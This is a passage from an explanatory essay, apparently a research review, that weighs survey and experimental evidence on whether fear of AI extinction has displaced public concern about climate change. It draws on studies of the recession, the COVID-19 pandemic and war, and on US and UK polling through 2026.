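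None of these accounts lists fear of AI catastrophe among the causes. E&E News' *Climate change alarms are flashing. Washington isn't paying attention* does mention AI, but as one reason electricity bills have risen. In it, Craig McLean, a former chief scientist of the US weather and oceans agency, complains that environmental activists are "too distracted" by the cost of living, including those bills, to campaign on climate change. The absence of AI catastrophe from these explanations is some evidence that fear of it has not had a large effect, though not strong evidence, since voters and commentators do not always know why an issue has faded.

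### What the timing should show

The two explanations differ most clearly on when climate change should have lost ground. Lazar and colleagues observed at the time that the idea of extinction from AI went mainstream in 2023, so it can hardly have displaced climate change among the general public before then. If living costs and war were responsible, the decline should have begun earlier, with the inflation of 2021 and 2022 and the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Swedish survey fits this earlier timing. The YouGov figures fit either explanation, because the fall from 14% to 6% between 2020 and 2025 could have happened mostly before 2023 or mostly after it.

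A decline that began before 2023 would not rule out concern about AI contributing later. Suppose the YouGov figure had already fallen to 8% by spring 2023. Concern about AI could not have caused the first six points of the decline, but it might have caused the last two. It might also have stopped the figure from recovering, in which case its effect would be larger than two points, but the graph would not show the recovery it prevented.

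The pattern of the decline after 2023 can therefore also help identify its cause. If AI risk is responsible, concern about climate change should fall soon after surges of alarm about AI, such as the one in May 2023, even when prices are steady and no war has broken out. If living costs are responsible, those surges should make no difference, and concern about climate change should recover as household finances improve, even while alarm about AI keeps growing. If partisan conflict is responsible, concern about climate change should shift around elections and changes of party leadership, mostly among supporters of particular parties.

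Comparing countries can help separate the effects of living costs and AI risk when both become prominent at the same time. If living costs are displacing climate concern, it should fall most where energy prices rose fastest, including in countries where few people discuss AI extinction, whereas if AI risk is responsible, the fall should be largest where news organisations cover that risk heavily. The two effects are especially hard to separate by date alone in 2026, because the war with Iran raised fuel prices when AI was already a prominent political issue.

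## Whether a new worry reduces worry about climate: recession, pandemic and war

If people have a finite pool of worry, a recession, a pandemic or a war should make them worry less about climate change. Researchers have tested this hypothesis with all three, because each gave many people something new and urgent to worry about.

### The 2008 recession

The best early evidence that a new worry reduces worry about climate came from the 2008 recession. According to *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), Kahn and Kotchen found that Americans' belief in global warming and support for climate policy were lower where unemployment was higher, and Meyer reached a similar conclusion in 2022. In Britain, the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this as doubt about whether the problem was real or severe.

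Studies that followed the same individuals through a downturn have typically not found that it reduced their concern about climate change, according to *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022). A fall in concern between one sample and the next may be due to the recession or to something else that happened in those years, such as the partisan fight over the American cap-and-trade bill. Beiser-McGrath suggested that the studies that found no effect may have looked at downturns too mild to change people's priorities.

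### Britain during lockdown

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019. In June 2020, after three months of pandemic lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again.

The average answer did not change significantly on three of the four questions about how serious climate change is. On the fourth, which asked how serious it was for respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Divided by the spread of the answers, that is a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.09, less than half of what researchers conventionally call small. Beliefs about whether climate change is real shifted slightly towards acceptance. For example, agreement that claims about human influence on the climate are exaggerated fell by 0.13 points.

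Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% of respondents chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Climate news might have cancelled out an effect of the pandemic. Between the two surveys, young people held climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protested, wildfires burned in Australia, and the government legally committed to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues doubted this explanation because hearing about the strikes, protests or fires did not predict a change in how serious people thought climate change was. A bigger limitation is that they asked what people believed about climate change, not how they felt about it.

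With a similar design in the same country, Beiser-McGrath reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He used the British Election Study, a large panel whose members answered questions in November 2019 and again in June 2020, and fitted an equation of this form:

*Y(i,t) = α(i) + β × COVID(t) + controls + error*

*Y(i,t)* is person *i*'s answer at time *t*, and *α(i)* is that person's usual level, so the equation compares each person's later answer with their earlier one. *COVID(t)* is 0 for November 2019 and 1 for June 2020, which makes *β* the average change between the two dates.

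On a scale from 0 (prioritize economic growth) to 10 (prioritize the environment), *β* was −0.26. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points, or 1.1 points after adjusting for income and political position.

The two studies are compatible. Evensen and colleagues measured how serious people thought climate change was, while Beiser-McGrath measured whether people named it as the most important issue, and people who now named COVID-19 could not also name climate change. The number naming climate change or the environment also fell only slightly, by about one person in 125.

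Money worries seem to explain part of the shift towards the economy, which was especially large among people who had been confident of meeting their living costs before the pandemic and had since become very worried about them. Among people who were unemployed both before and after the outbreak, priorities moved towards the environment. But the share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by similar amounts however worried people were about living costs, so money worries do not explain that decline well. *β* also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two dates, and the November survey took place as a general election campaign was starting.

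### Attention fell much further than worry

Attention to the climate fell far more. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets mentioning the climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Even the highest monthly share between March and August 2020 (0.085%) was below the lowest of the previous year (0.104%). The word "covid" appeared in 1.5% of tweets.

The fall was steeper on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Links about climate change made up a median of 0.25% of each day's shares until late March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so an increase in other links doesn't fully explain the drop.

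Part of this drop may have been a return to normal, because the earlier period included the youth climate strikes and the Australian fires. Climate links became more common again in autumn 2020, when the United States had record wildfires, and the rebound was largest in the West, close to the fires. The pandemic was far from over, so events like these can evidently draw people's attention back to climate change even during a new threat. But sharing soon returned to a low level.

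Sisco and colleagues measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as worry about COVID-19 grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues), describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, a survey of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

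On days with more COVID-19 cases, respondents in the six cities thought less about climate change but were very slightly more worried about it, according to the statistical supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. The increase was about a sixth as large as the increase in worry about the economy. If people had a finite pool of worry, their worry about climate change should have decreased, though the increase is too small to be good evidence that fear of the virus made people more worried about the climate.

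In weeks when COVID-19 received more attention in the news and on social media, climate change and terrorism received less, but the economy and unemployment received more, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A new threat may therefore increase attention to the subjects it affects while reducing attention to others.

The main evidence that emotion declined as well as attention comes from *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a study of nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. An earlier study, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, had linked rising COVID-19 cases and deaths to less discussion of climate change on Twitter. The later study measured emotion in the tweets people did write, using three standard methods that score a text by its words. During surges of COVID-19,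 climate tweets contained fewer expressions of fear, anxiety and other negative emotions, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage of climate change, natural disasters and major political events. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

This result is harder to explain if only attention is limited. But different people may write about climate change during a COVID-19 surge than at other times. If the most anxious users switched to writing about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate.

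### A small decline in Norway

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, asked about worry directly. They followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020, before the virus was detected in Norway, to January 2021, and found that worry about climate change fell slightly. The average, including people who took part only once, went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

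That is about the same size as the 0.10-point fall on one of the British questions. Gregersen and colleagues reported a small but significant decrease, while Evensen and colleagues emphasised how little had changed. Their conclusions differ more than their numbers, partly because a sample of almost 8,000 people makes even a tiny change statistically significant.

Among the 2,065 Norwegians who also answered questions about infection, Gregersen and colleagues found no relationship between fear of infection and the fall in climate worry. If fear of the virus had displaced worry about climate change, the people most afraid of infection should have shown the largest falls. The researchers measured this fear only in January 2021, but the virus had not yet reached Norway a year earlier, so the level of fear in 2021 should be close to the increase over the year. The results for younger people also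 count against displacement, because those born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry even though they were no less worried about the virus than most older groups.

Norwegians were not very afraid of catching the virus themselves, so the result might have been different in a country with more deaths. The pandemic may also have displaced climate worry through fears about jobs or loneliness, which the questions about infection would not measure. The decline probably did not last, whatever its cause. Gregersen and colleagues cite surveys from the second half of 2021 in which worry about climate change reached a record high in several countries, including Norway.

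Timing may explain some of the other disagreements between studies. A comparison of spring 2020 with the previous autumn sets the first shock of the pandemic against an unusually active period for climate protest. By late 2021 the pandemic was a familiar problem.

At least one study found a large increase in concern about climate change. In *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, Zhang and Liu (2022) reported that the heads of 605 firms in Wuhan rated the risks of climate change at 3.57 out of 5 in October 2019 and 4.03 in April 2020. The increase was no larger among those who stayed in Wuhan during the outbreak than among those who spent it elsewhere. But the paper deserves little weight, because it gives two different averages for the survey between those dates and says the executives left Wuhan partly because of a university's semester break, which is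 an unlikely reason for company heads.

### Support for one threat at the expense of another

The surveys described so far compare people before and after the pandemic began. In April 2020, Bostrom and colleagues instead randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. They ended the survey for 800 of these people by asking which of six kinds of research, three on each threat, the government should fund.

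| Average number of research policies supported | After questions about the coronavirus | After questions about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research (out of 3) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research (out of 3) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Both (out of 6) | 2.33 | 2.45 |

People who had just answered questions about the coronavirus supported fewer kinds of climate research than people who had answered questions about climate change. In the coronavirus group, 64% supported none, compared with 41% in the climate group. The totals in the bottom row are almost equal, as we would expect if the budget were fixed.

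But the experiment had no group that answered questions about something neutral, so we can't tell whether thinking about the virus reduced support for climate research or thinking about climate change increased it. Bostrom and colleagues also cautioned that respondents, who were answering to get past a paywall, may not have thought deeply. Someone in a hurry may tick two or three boxes, starting with whatever is on their mind, and then stop, so their answers could reflect limited patience rather than limited worry.

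In the same survey, people who supported more kinds of pandemic research also tended to support more kinds of climate research, even though directing them to think about one threat shifted their support towards it. The correlation was 0.41 after adjustment for political orientation.

### How anxious people can hide a trade-off

Those two results illustrate the main pitfall in this research. Some people generally worry more than others, and these differences can hide a trade-off between worries within each person. In the invented example below, four people rate their worries from 0 to 10 before and after a new threat appears.

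| Person | Climate worry before | Climate worry after | Worry about the new threat before | Worry about the new threat after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Each person has a fixed pool of worry, so every point of worry about the new threat removes a point of worry about climate change. Yet a researcher who surveyed these people only afterwards would find a perfect positive correlation between the two worries, because D is the most worried about both and A the least. The researcher might well conclude that fear of the new threat had made people more worried about climate change.

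Differences between people are large enough to cause this mistake. In *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, a study that surveyed the same people four times, only 13% of the variation in climate worry came from changes within individuals. The other 87% came from lasting differences between people, which can easily hide a small trade-off in a single survey.

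The American survey by Sisco and colleagues has the same problem. Among people similar in party, ideology, age, income and other characteristics, those who rated their worry about COVID-19 one point higher rated their worry about climate change about half a point higher. A general tendency to worry cannot fully explain this, because people who worried more about COVID-19 were hardly more worried about illegal immigration. Trust in scientists might also have led some people to take both the virus and climate change seriously. Both explanations could contribute to the link even if worry about the virus did not increase anyone's worry about climate change.

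A correlation across people can also look like a trade-off when there is none. In the same survey, Republicans were less worried than Democrats about climate change and more worried about immigration. A researcher could mistake this political difference for competition between the two worries, even if neither worry had reduced the other in anyone.

Surveys best avoid the trap when they follow the same people and compare each person's change in one worry with their change in the other. In the invented table, climate worry falls most for the person whose new worry rises most, which shows the trade-off clearly. The averages show only that climate worry fell from 7 to 4.5, which something unrelated to the new threat could have caused. This is why the weak relationship between infection fears and changes in climate worry in Norway is more informative than the overall decline.

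Sisco and colleagues also reported that people whose worry about COVID-19 had risen tended to be more worried about climate change. This is better evidence than a comparison at a single date, but it seems to relate the change in people's worry about COVID-19 to their level of worry about climate, not to a change in it. Naturally anxious people may react more strongly to a new virus and may already have been more worried about the climate.

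Even in a study that follows the same people over time, a person who loses a job or sleeps badly for a month may become more worried about everything, which could hide a trade-off. Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who hears about the new threat. It works best when a comparison group hears about neither threat. Even then, the effect of reading a few sentences may disappear within minutes.

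### War

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52% chose 10, meaning their lives had changed completely. They also rated how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years.

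People whose lives the war had changed completely were the most worried about climate change. After adjustment for age, sex and region, their odds of high rather than low climate concern were 2.35 times those of people who rated the war's effect at 5 or less. An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. Before adjustment, 56% of the most affected people had high climate concern, compared with 44% of the least affected. The figure was only 40% among people who rated the effect from 6 to 9, so concern did not rise steadily with the effect of the war.

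Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpret the result as a sign that severe crises make people more aware of other dangers. They suggest that war destroys people's assumptions about safety, and that seeing power stations and other infrastructure collapse makes climate disruption easier to imagine. This is plausible, but the survey was done only once, with no comparable answers from before the war, so anxious people may have given high ratings to both questions. Some respondents may also prefer the ends of any scale, and so answer "10" about the war and "very worried" about climate change.

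The wording of the climate question is another problem. When missiles have damaged the electricity grid, a person could reasonably become more afraid of bad weather, such as a cold winter, without becoming more worried about global warming. Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge that respondents may not have separated climate change from the environmental damage caused by fighting. Almost half of all respondents reported high climate concern, which shows that it can coexist with extreme hardship, but the survey cannot show whether the war increased or reduced that concern.

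Evidence from countries not directly at war is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe two experiments. In one, Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans who read messages mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read messages only about climate change. As in the American experiment, the comparison group was thinking about climate change, which may itself have raised support. In the other, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

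### From the pandemic to AI

For most people AI catastrophe is a less immediate threat than the pandemic, when schools closed and governments published daily death counts. If several months of lockdown hardly changed how serious British people thought climate change was, reading about AI extinction is unlikely to change it much. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. If so, worry about AI should displace it less easily now than worry about the recession did in 2008.

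The effect on attention should also be smaller, because people talk about AI catastrophe much less than they talked about COVID-19 in 2020. If AI catastrophe appeared in a tenth as many British tweets as the word "covid" did, and climate change lost attention at the same rate as in the pandemic, the share of tweets about the climate would fall from 0.145% to about 0.137%. This is a rough illustration, since part of the fall in 2020 may have had other causes.

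Still, the pandemic may be a poor guide in some respects, because COVID-19 was an urgent danger to people's health, whereas AI catastrophe, like climate change, is a long-term danger to humanity. If people have a limited amount of worry for distant dangers, AI could compete with climate change more directly than the virus did. Gregersen and colleagues cite a study of Japan after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster that found anxiety about nuclear accidents rose while anxiety about global warming fell. This is perhaps the closest precedent for fear of a dangerous technology, although the Japanese public had just seen a real accident.

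The pandemic studies also cover short periods, mostly between a few months and two years. They show that attention to climate change can recover after a shock, but concern about AI might grow for a decade without receding. If attention to climate change declined slowly over that time, instead of collapsing as it did in spring 2020, a survey that compared one year with the next could easily miss the decline.

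There is equally little reason to expect fear of AI to increase worry about climate change. In Ukraine, higher climate concern appeared only among people whose lives the war had completely changed, and nobody has had a comparable experience of AI catastrophe. AI could affect climate concern more strongly by putting people out of work, because the British panel suggests that people who start to fear they can't meet their living costs give the environment lower priority. But that effect would come from economic insecurity, and would occur even if nobody believed that AI could cause human extinction.

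## What experiments and polls show about AI risk and climate concern

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar and a co-author apply Weber's finite pool of worry to AI. They argue that people may worry too much about a murderous machine like Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, and too little about the climate, because Skynet makes a gripping story and climate change does not.

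As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read articles about AI catastrophe and then measured their worry about climate change. The closest experiments measure how messages about AI change people's opinions of AI or their willingness to campaign on it. Polls measure concern about both issues, but they cannot isolate the effect of one on the other.

### Extinction headlines and AI's other harms

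In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Their study prompted Narayanan to say publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument.

The two political scientists ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and nobody took part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

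Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for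 the large number of hypotheses, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
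| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not reduce how seriously they took its immediate harms. Six of the seven estimated effects for immediate harms are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

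In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought AI's immediate harms would have less impact (a difference of −0.42), as the distraction argument predicts. The adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is good evidence against a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a fall of 0.1. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, which might explain some of the difference between the studies, and chance might explain the rest.

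In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### What the experiments leave open about climate

Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with other harms from AI, not with climate change. A reader who thinks AI could end humanity has some reason to think it could also take people's jobs. So even if reading about extinction made people more concerned about AI's immediate harms, it might not make them more concerned about climate change.

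The ratings also measure beliefs about AI, not worry. Someone can think AI is very likely to spread misinformation without worrying about it, so even among AI risks the study does not directly test the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

The study may have come closer to testing climate concern than its main results suggest. Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" among their 19 outcomes, but in the main text they neither report an estimate for it nor say whether climate change was one of those issues. They also asked participants to rank outcomes, which would make competition easiest to see, but the main text doesn't include those estimates either. Study 3, the largest of the three, dropped both measures. The data are public on Harvard Dataverse, so if the issues included climate change, a reanalysis could provide the first experimental estimate of the effect that climate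 advocates fear.

Such an estimate could still miss a small effect. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest standardised effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

*d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)*

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If Study 3 divided its 4,800 participants equally, each group had 1,200 people and *d* is about 0.11. For a yes-or-no question to which half of people answer yes, that is a difference of nearly six percentage points. With Study 1's 3,000 participants, *d* is about 0.14.

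Effects in this field can be smaller than that. Evensen and colleagues measured how serious British people thought climate change was after three months of lockdown, and the largest change they found was 0.09. An experiment the size of Study 3 would detect an effect of 0.09 only about 60% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.05 reliably would require about 6,300 people in each group.

Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured climate worry both before and after the experiment, because this worry varies much more between people than within one person over time. If the two measurements correlated at 0.8, groups of 1,200 would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.07.

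Participants spent only a few minutes with five headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news, conversation and politics. A larger sample would not solve this problem. By 2024 many people in the control group had presumably also heard that AI might cause extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of the idea becoming widely known. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

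Longer exposure can change minds about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Across the whole audience, the median estimate after the event was 70%, assuming AI development continued unimpeded. These people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares is a co-author of the book. Still, the event was a much stronger treatment than five headlines. Neither survey asked about climate change, though a few questions would have been easy to add.

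An online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and others deals with AI and energy conservation. It concerns the energy AI uses, so it bears on complaints about data centres, not on fear of extinction.

### Messages about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages about AI make people more willing to act politically. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a fourth read nothing. The pessimistic politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, not extinction.

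In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Willingness to campaign followed a different pattern. In the group that read nothing, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on that share, and the other two statements reduced it by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of all participants signed one.

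Alarm about AI and jobs made people want more from politicians without making them more willing to act themselves. If fear of extinction from AI works the same way, it diverts little of the effort voters might otherwise put into climate campaigns. But Battiston and colleagues did not offer participants a climate petition, so their experiment cannot show whether alarm about AI makes people less likely to sign one.

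About two months later, they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about seven points or more. The original effect of the pessimistic statement was about that large, so some of it may have survived unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that the effect of one message fades quickly, and any effect of a single article about AI on climate worry would probably fade too. No experiment has followed people who see a new article every week, so the result may not apply to them.

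### How a question can force a trade-off

Polls can track opinion over years, but the way a question is asked can make one concern seem to crowd out another. In the invented example below, four people rate three worries from 0 to 10 in each of two years. Their ratings for living costs stay the same.

| Person | Living costs | Climate, first year | Climate, second year | AI, first year | AI, second year | Biggest worry |
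|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 9 | Climate, then AI |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 9 | Climate, then AI |
| C | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6 | Climate both times |
| D | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | Living costs both times |

Nobody becomes less worried about climate change, and its average rating rises from 7.25 to 7.75. But if a pollster asks each person to name one problem, the share naming climate change falls from 75% to 25%. In the second year, twice as many people name AI as climate change, even though the two have the same average rating.

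When people can choose two problems instead of one, the share choosing climate change falls less, from 100% to 75%, while the share choosing living costs falls from 100% to 25%. Person D stops choosing climate change despite being more worried about it than before.

The polling company YouGov asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, then asked about each threat separately, including whether the government should be making contingency plans for it. The figures come from a January 2022 survey (YouGov, 2022) and a 2023 survey that followed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction (YouGov, 2023).

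| | January 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *Likely cause of extinction (up to three choices)* | | |
| AI | 7% | 17% |
| Climate change | 42% | 38% |
| Nuclear war | 43% | 55% |
| *Government should plan for it (each threat separately)* | | |
| AI | 43% | 64% |
| Climate change | 81% | 82% |
| Nuclear war | 79% | 88% |

The share of respondents choosing climate change fell by four points as the share choosing AI rose by ten when choices were limited, but without a limit, support for planning for AI rose by 21 points and support for planning for climate change did not fall. Even with the limit, respondents may not have switched from climate change to AI. Nuclear war gained more than AI did, probably because Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the first survey. The percentages for 2022 also add up to about two choices per person, so many people could have added AI without dropping another choice.

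The results change again when people come up with their own answers. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people named three likely causes of extinction without seeing a list. Climate change came first, named by 58%, while 42% named nuclear war and other weapons of mass destruction and 9% named AI. The question format is a likelier explanation for the difference from YouGov's survey than a sharp rise in concern about climate change and a sharp fall in concern about AI within a year.

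Separate ratings have the opposite weakness, because respondents can express concern about one more thing without lowering their other ratings. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. The average respondent was at least somewhat concerned about four of them, and one in ten was concerned about all nine, including alien invasion. When YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, 43% said they were concerned, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. If ratings of AI and climate change both rise, some of the increase may come from people becoming more willing to say they are concerned.

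### Worry about both since 2022

Worry about climate change in the United States has not fallen since 2023, though it should have if fear of AI were reducing it. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in March 2026, close to the record of 46% in 2020. The only figure below 40% in the past decade was 39% in 2023. Gallup runs this survey each March, so that low point came before the statement on extinction.

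Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 39% to 44% could be partly chance, but a large fall is much harder to reconcile with these figures.

Over the same period, fear of AI catastrophe grew. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit focused on public awareness of AI catastrophe, has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. The group warns that this is a rough measure. It reports only AI's share, not the other answers, which would show which threats AI had replaced.

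*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others, which is consistent with the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected.

Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asks Americans to choose the three most serious issues facing the country. The share who chose climate change held steady from 2022 to 2024, then fell by almost half (Research!America, 2026).

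| Measure, United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal about climate change (Gallup) | 40% or more | 39% | 40% or more | 40% or more | 44% |
| Name AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |
| Choose climate change among three most serious issues (Research!America) | 26.5% | 28.1% | 26.4% | no figure | 14.5% |

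The last row is the best evidence in these polls that climate change has lost ground, but most explanations don't fit the timing well. Climate change held its share through the first surge of alarm about AI in 2023 and through the years of highest inflation. The later fall coincides with faster growth in fear of AI, but also with President Trump's second term.

The drop in climate's share may also come from the survey itself. The share choosing "political conflict" went from 27.2% in 2024 to exactly zero in 2026, so the list of answers probably changed. National security also lost about half its share, and there is no obvious reason why fear of AI would make people consider national security less serious.

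Pew Research Center surveys suggest that Americans have become more pessimistic about climate action rather than indifferent to it. In March 2026, 62% said that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points in four years (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026). Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, the figure rose 18 points to 69%. Yet 87% of this group wanted the federal government to do more, and about six in ten called climate change a very big problem for the country (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who have lost hope may put less effort into an issue while worrying about it just as much. The reversal of American climate policy under Trump is a more obvious cause of this pessimism than AI.

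In April 2026, 68% of Americans still thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

### The pattern among liberals and conservatives

National averages could hide crowding out in one part of the population, such as a group whose fear of AI has grown. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI will end the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

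Gallup found that only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change in 2026, the lowest figure on record. The national figure was five points higher than in 2023, so any real increase must have come from Democrats and independents, the groups that include most liberals. If worry about AI displaced worry about climate change, climate worry should instead have fallen among liberals and held steady among conservatives.

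This is some of the strongest polling evidence against a large effect on personal worry. But it compares groups, not individuals, and partisanship may explain both trends. Gallup suggests that climate worry is high partly because the Trump administration has cast doubt on climate change and undone earlier policies. Liberals who distrust technology companies, or the administration's friendliness towards them, may have become more afraid of AI for related reasons. Fear of AI could then have kept climate worry slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, and the averages would not show it.

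The political divide also shows that polls can be misleading when they limit respondents' choices. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans chose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. A year later, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Opinion changed during that year, and the second question covers more than extinction. But Democrats in the first survey had also used many of their choices on climate change, which 56% of them picked, compared with 12% of Republicans. When people can pick only a few risks, concern about the climate can leave them without a choice to use on AI.

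Some people do see AI risk and climate change as competing priorities, and deliberately put climate change first. In earlier research by Rethink Priorities, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. If the same shares held in the wider population, about 9% of people would have rejected the statement because they considered other priorities more important.

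### A grave danger that few people put first

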